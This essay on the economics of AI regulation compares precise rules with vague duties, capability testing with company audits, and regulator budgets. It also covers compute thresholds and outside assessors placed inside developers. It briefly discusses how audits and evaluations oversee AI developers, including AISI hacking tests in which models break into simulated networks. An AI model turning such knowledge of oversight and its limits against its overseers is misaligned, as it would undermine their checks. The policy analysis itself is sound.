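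A company's lawyers apply the law whenever they decide whether the company may release a model, even if no court is involved. Six developers that each release three models a year would apply it 18 times a year. At that rate, the vague duty is cheaper if better tools make the precise rule's threshold obsolete after a year, but the precise rule is much cheaper if the threshold lasts two years. This makes a precise rule hard to justify for hacking, where tests go out of date quickly. Fake nudes suit a precise rule better, because it would apply to hundreds of products and the definition of nakedness will not change.

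Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* develops a counterargument. Firms know their own compliance costs and the regulator doesn't, but the regulator can learn something about those costs by watching what firms do before settling the requirement. Firms that guessed wrong must then pay to adjust, so waiting works best when adjustment is cheap. For AI, the cost of adjusting depends on what has to change. Anthropic built a new filter in under three weeks in June, whereas retraining a large model could cost $100 million. A vague duty may be tolerable for filters, but a developer needs to know before training starts whether the model itself will violate the law.

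### Limits that a neighbour can check

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, since a tax lets people continue if they value the activity more than the harm it does. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that governments often use crude limits instead because they are easier to enforce. If a government taxes Sunday sales of alcohol, a shop can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to go through its books. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open.

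In their model, an enforcer gains *R* from winning a case. Proving a breach costs *c* under either rule, while finding one costs *K* under the tax and almost nothing under the ban. The enforcer therefore pursues tax evaders only if *R* > *K* + *c*, but pursues ban violators whenever *R* > *c*. When *R* is between *c* and *K* + *c*, the enforcer will enforce only the ban, and the ban can be the better policy even though it stops some sales worth allowing.

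Suppose winning a case is worth £100,000 to an AI regulator and proving it costs £40,000. Finding out whether an image app's safeguards are adequate costs another £150,000 in expert work. The regulator would spend £190,000 to gain £100,000, so it would leave the app alone. It would still act against an app with a button marked "undress", because it could see the button without paying for expert work.

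Glaeser and Shleifer think the argument is strongest where neighbours and competitors do most of the detecting. It fits the first morning of the EU's nudification ban, when two journalists checked ten websites without any official powers. But outsiders can't check every crude limit. No neighbour can count the operations in a training run, so a regulator enforcing a compute threshold depends on the developer's own figures and on people inside the company. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has opened separate complaint channels for whistleblowers, the public and firms that build on other companies' models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those channels lower *K* for rules that outsiders can't check.

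Glaeser and Shleifer argue that rewarding enforcers more would also encourage them to bring bad cases. They admit that crude limits also invite workarounds. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to get around the export limits.

### Testing capabilities or auditing the company

Suppose a law names *k* capabilities, a developer releases *m* models a year, and testing one model for one capability costs *t*. Capability testing then costs the developer

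*k* × *m* × *t*

a year. The alternative is one yearly audit of the whole company, at a cost of *A*. Take invented values of *m* = 3, *t* = £1 million and *A* = £8 million. Testing for one capability costs £3 million, for two £6 million, for three £9 million and for five £15 million. The third capability tips the balance, because

*A* ÷ (*m* × *t*) = 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7.

So if testing and auditing provided the same amount of safety, a legislature worried about one or two abilities should test for them, and one with a longer list should audit. But they almost certainly don't, because a test can examine one danger closely but can't find a danger nobody thought of, or a badly guarded model. An audit can find both, though it may examine each only briefly.

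Now suppose the developer's models would cause £100 million of expected harm a year, and that testing for a capability and acting on the result would halve the harm from that capability.

| Source of harm | Expected harm | Harm prevented by testing | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | £40 million | £20 million | £3 million |
| Capability 2 | £20 million | £10 million | £3 million |
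| Capability 3 | £10 million | £5 million | £3 million |
| Capability 4 | £5 million | £2.5 million | £3 million |
| Capability 5 | £5 million | £2.5 million | £3 million |
| Everything else | £20 million | None | None |

Testing for the first three capabilities costs £9 million and prevents £35 million of harm, a net gain of £26 million. The fourth and fifth tests cost more than they save. If an audit prevents a fifth of the harm from every source, it costs £8 million and saves £20 million, a net gain of £12 million, so the three tests are better value even though they cost more.

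The best choice here is to do both. After the three tests, £65 million of expected harm remains. The audit costs £8 million and prevents a fifth of that harm, or £13 million. It would be worth adding as long as it prevented at least about 12 per cent of the remaining harm (8 ÷ 65). No one knows whether real audits of AI companies achieve that. The evidence on compulsory planning in other industries is encouraging but doesn't include a percentage.

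In *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, Carrigan and Harrington (2015) review older regulation and similarly conclude that no single instrument meets all of a regulator's goals at once. They also find that some of the best evidence for gentler instruments, such as disclosure and voluntary programmes, comes from cases where regulators paired them with traditional rules.

### What the regulators have to spend

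The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). Fewer work directly on enforcement. Just before the Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, Politis counted 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expected about 40 more posts in those units during 2027. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million its British counterpart started with.

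Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain advocates more enforcement, so its number is a target rather than a neutral forecast. The Digital Omnibus has added to the AI Office's workload by giving it more AI systems to supervise. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but left the amount to the ordinary budget.

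Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Some of the money goes to research and grants. The institute can test a model and warn ministers, but it doesn't enforce an AI law.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In November the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget understates what the federal government can do, because the June executive order gives the decision about hacking thresholds to the National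 Security Agency. The agency's work on this is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much testing it does.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Can it compel a developer to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in two enforcement units in summer 2026 | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | No |
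| US testing centre | No current public figure | $10 million a year | No |

IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the American centre, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which is higher than ABC News's figure because IFP counts part of a two-year loan from another government fund. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's minimal figure. IFP based its estimate on conversations with evaluation organisations and a comparison with AISI's staff numbers, but those organisations would benefit from a larger market for their work.

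At the invented prices above, testing six developers for one capability would cost £18 million a year, more than twice the American centre's budget. Testing them for five capabilities would cost £90 million a year, more than AISI's budget. Governments with long lists of dangers will have to make developers pay for most of the testing, and then find a way to check those tests.

### What a serious test costs

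Evaluators seldom publish their prices, but a rough calculation is possible. The computing can be surprisingly cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so 12 such runs would come to about $2,000. Building the network took five months. IFP puts the full yearly cost of a technical government employee at about $350,000. A team of six, an invented number, would therefore cost

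6 × $350,000 × 5/12 = $875,000

over those five months, before paying any outside specialists.

IFP's budget has the same pattern. It allots $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, and it budgets computing at only 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads. Staff costs are high partly because people have to read the results. An evaluator may have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it failed because the question was flawed, or succeeded by brute force.

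Once somebody has built a test, other governments and developers can share it, which would bring *t* well below £1 million. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic for hacking tests. A model first completed AISI's 32-step network in the spring of 2026, and before the end of the year two models were completing a far harder one every time. If a law sets a fixed threshold, though, its tests can stay in use for longer, because an old test can still show that a model has crossed the threshold even when it no longer shows by how much.

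Trials with people cost more. A biology trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success rate would need about 700 participants. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, the maximum in the 2025 trial, they would spend 109,200 hours in the laboratory. At £15 an hour, their time would cost about £1.6 million, before the cost of laboratory space, supplies and supervisors.

### The postponed high-risk duties

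The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, lending and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, the technical standards for complying with the rules and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late, so keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. Recital 2 adds that such delays, including in the national arrangements for assessing products, had already made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

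Kaplow's theory explains why late standards are so expensive. The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. When a regulator saves money by issuing those standards late, it shifts the expense to the companies it regulates. Each company has to hire people to work out what the general terms require, and may have to redo the work when the standards come out.

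The nudification ban began to apply to companies much sooner, seven months after the political deal, because it needed no technical standards or accredited assessors. That speed is an advantage of a narrow ban. But the ban only deferred some of the expense, since authorities still have to prove that a given product's safeguards are inadequate, and several countries had no authority ready to do this.

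The postponement leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protections for at least another 16 months. Some will wait longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can go on selling new copies. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to change the design significantly.

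The recitals give no figure for compliance costs, but a simple calculation shows why a company's size matters. If a company needed ten specialists to meet California's or New York's duties, it would spend $3.5 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 each. That is 0.7 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for the main duties, and 17.5 per cent for one with $20 million. Private salaries are higher than government ones, so the actual cost may be higher. The EU addresses this problem by simplifying its requirements for smaller firms. For example, the Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality-management system previously open only to the very smallest.

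### Computation as a first filter

A regulator can avoid most of the cost of testing by exempting most models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues for a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the law would restrict only the models that the tests showed to be dangerous. Testing every new model would ruin start-ups and waste effort on models that predictably pose no risk.

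Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests costs £1 million per model, so testing them all costs £1 billion. Testing only the 20 models above a compute threshold would cost £20 million. If ten of the 1,000 models are dangerous and eight of those are above the threshold, finding the other two by testing everything would cost another £980 million, or £490 million each. That would be far too much to spend on finding a model that makes fake nudes, but it may be well worth spending to find one that could help start a pandemic.

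A cheap automated test before full testing would reduce the cost. At £10,000 a model, screening the remaining 980 costs £9.8 million. If the screen flags 30 of them for full testing, including both dangerous ones, the total is about £40 million, or £20 million for each dangerous model found.

Critics of compute thresholds call them a crude proxy and want to measure dangerous abilities directly. They also point out that some models gain ability from heavier computation after training, and that developers might hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. Transformer replies that anyone spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. It suggests either counting the computation done after training too, or covering any model that matches the abilities of those above the threshold. It admits that the second option is "a bit of a fudge". That option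 is also circular, because someone has to test a model to know that it matches.

The critics' point about crudeness is weaker against a filter than against a rule that imposes restrictions directly. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and is likely in biology because of small specialised models. Transformer also proposed raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved safe. But leading models can now break into hardened networks, and smaller ones will learn to do the same with less computation, so the threshold for hacking should probably be lowered over time.

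A compute threshold also gives companies less opportunity to lobby than leaving officials to choose whom to inspect. Carrigan and Harrington report that regulators get more compliance for their money by concentrating on firms with bad records, but that this discretion exposes the regulators to lobbying. Companies can lobby over a published threshold too, but only while the legislature is setting it for everyone.

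### Outside assessors inside the companies

Private organisations do much of the checking in late 2026, using access that the developers have granted them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

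In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

At IFP's rate, six resident assessors would cost $2.1 million a year, far less than the £8 million audit in the worked comparison. If they could do the same job, auditing would be cheaper than testing even one capability. Six people can't examine everything a company the size of Anthropic does, but they don't have to start from nothing each year, and they can notice things nobody would have thought to ask for.

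These assessors have less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. An examiner works for the state and has legal powers, whereas a developer invited these assessors in and no AI law obliges it to keep them. The company can also influence which questions they ask, because the scope is agreed with it. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand information and access to a model, but it has few people to exercise those powers, and some of its procedures aren't finished. In November the Commission's rules for proceedings against AI systems were still in draft, and in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Office information.

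Nine months before the first of these arrangements, Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and look at the whole company. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the technical means to do that. METR's access to Anthropic sounds closer to the second level than the first, though outsiders can judge that only from published reports.

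They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Charging the audited company, the obvious way to pay for audits, would make the auditor depend on its subject for income, so they call for urgent work on alternatives. They also call for a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits, though the proposed safeguards would restrict their own employers.
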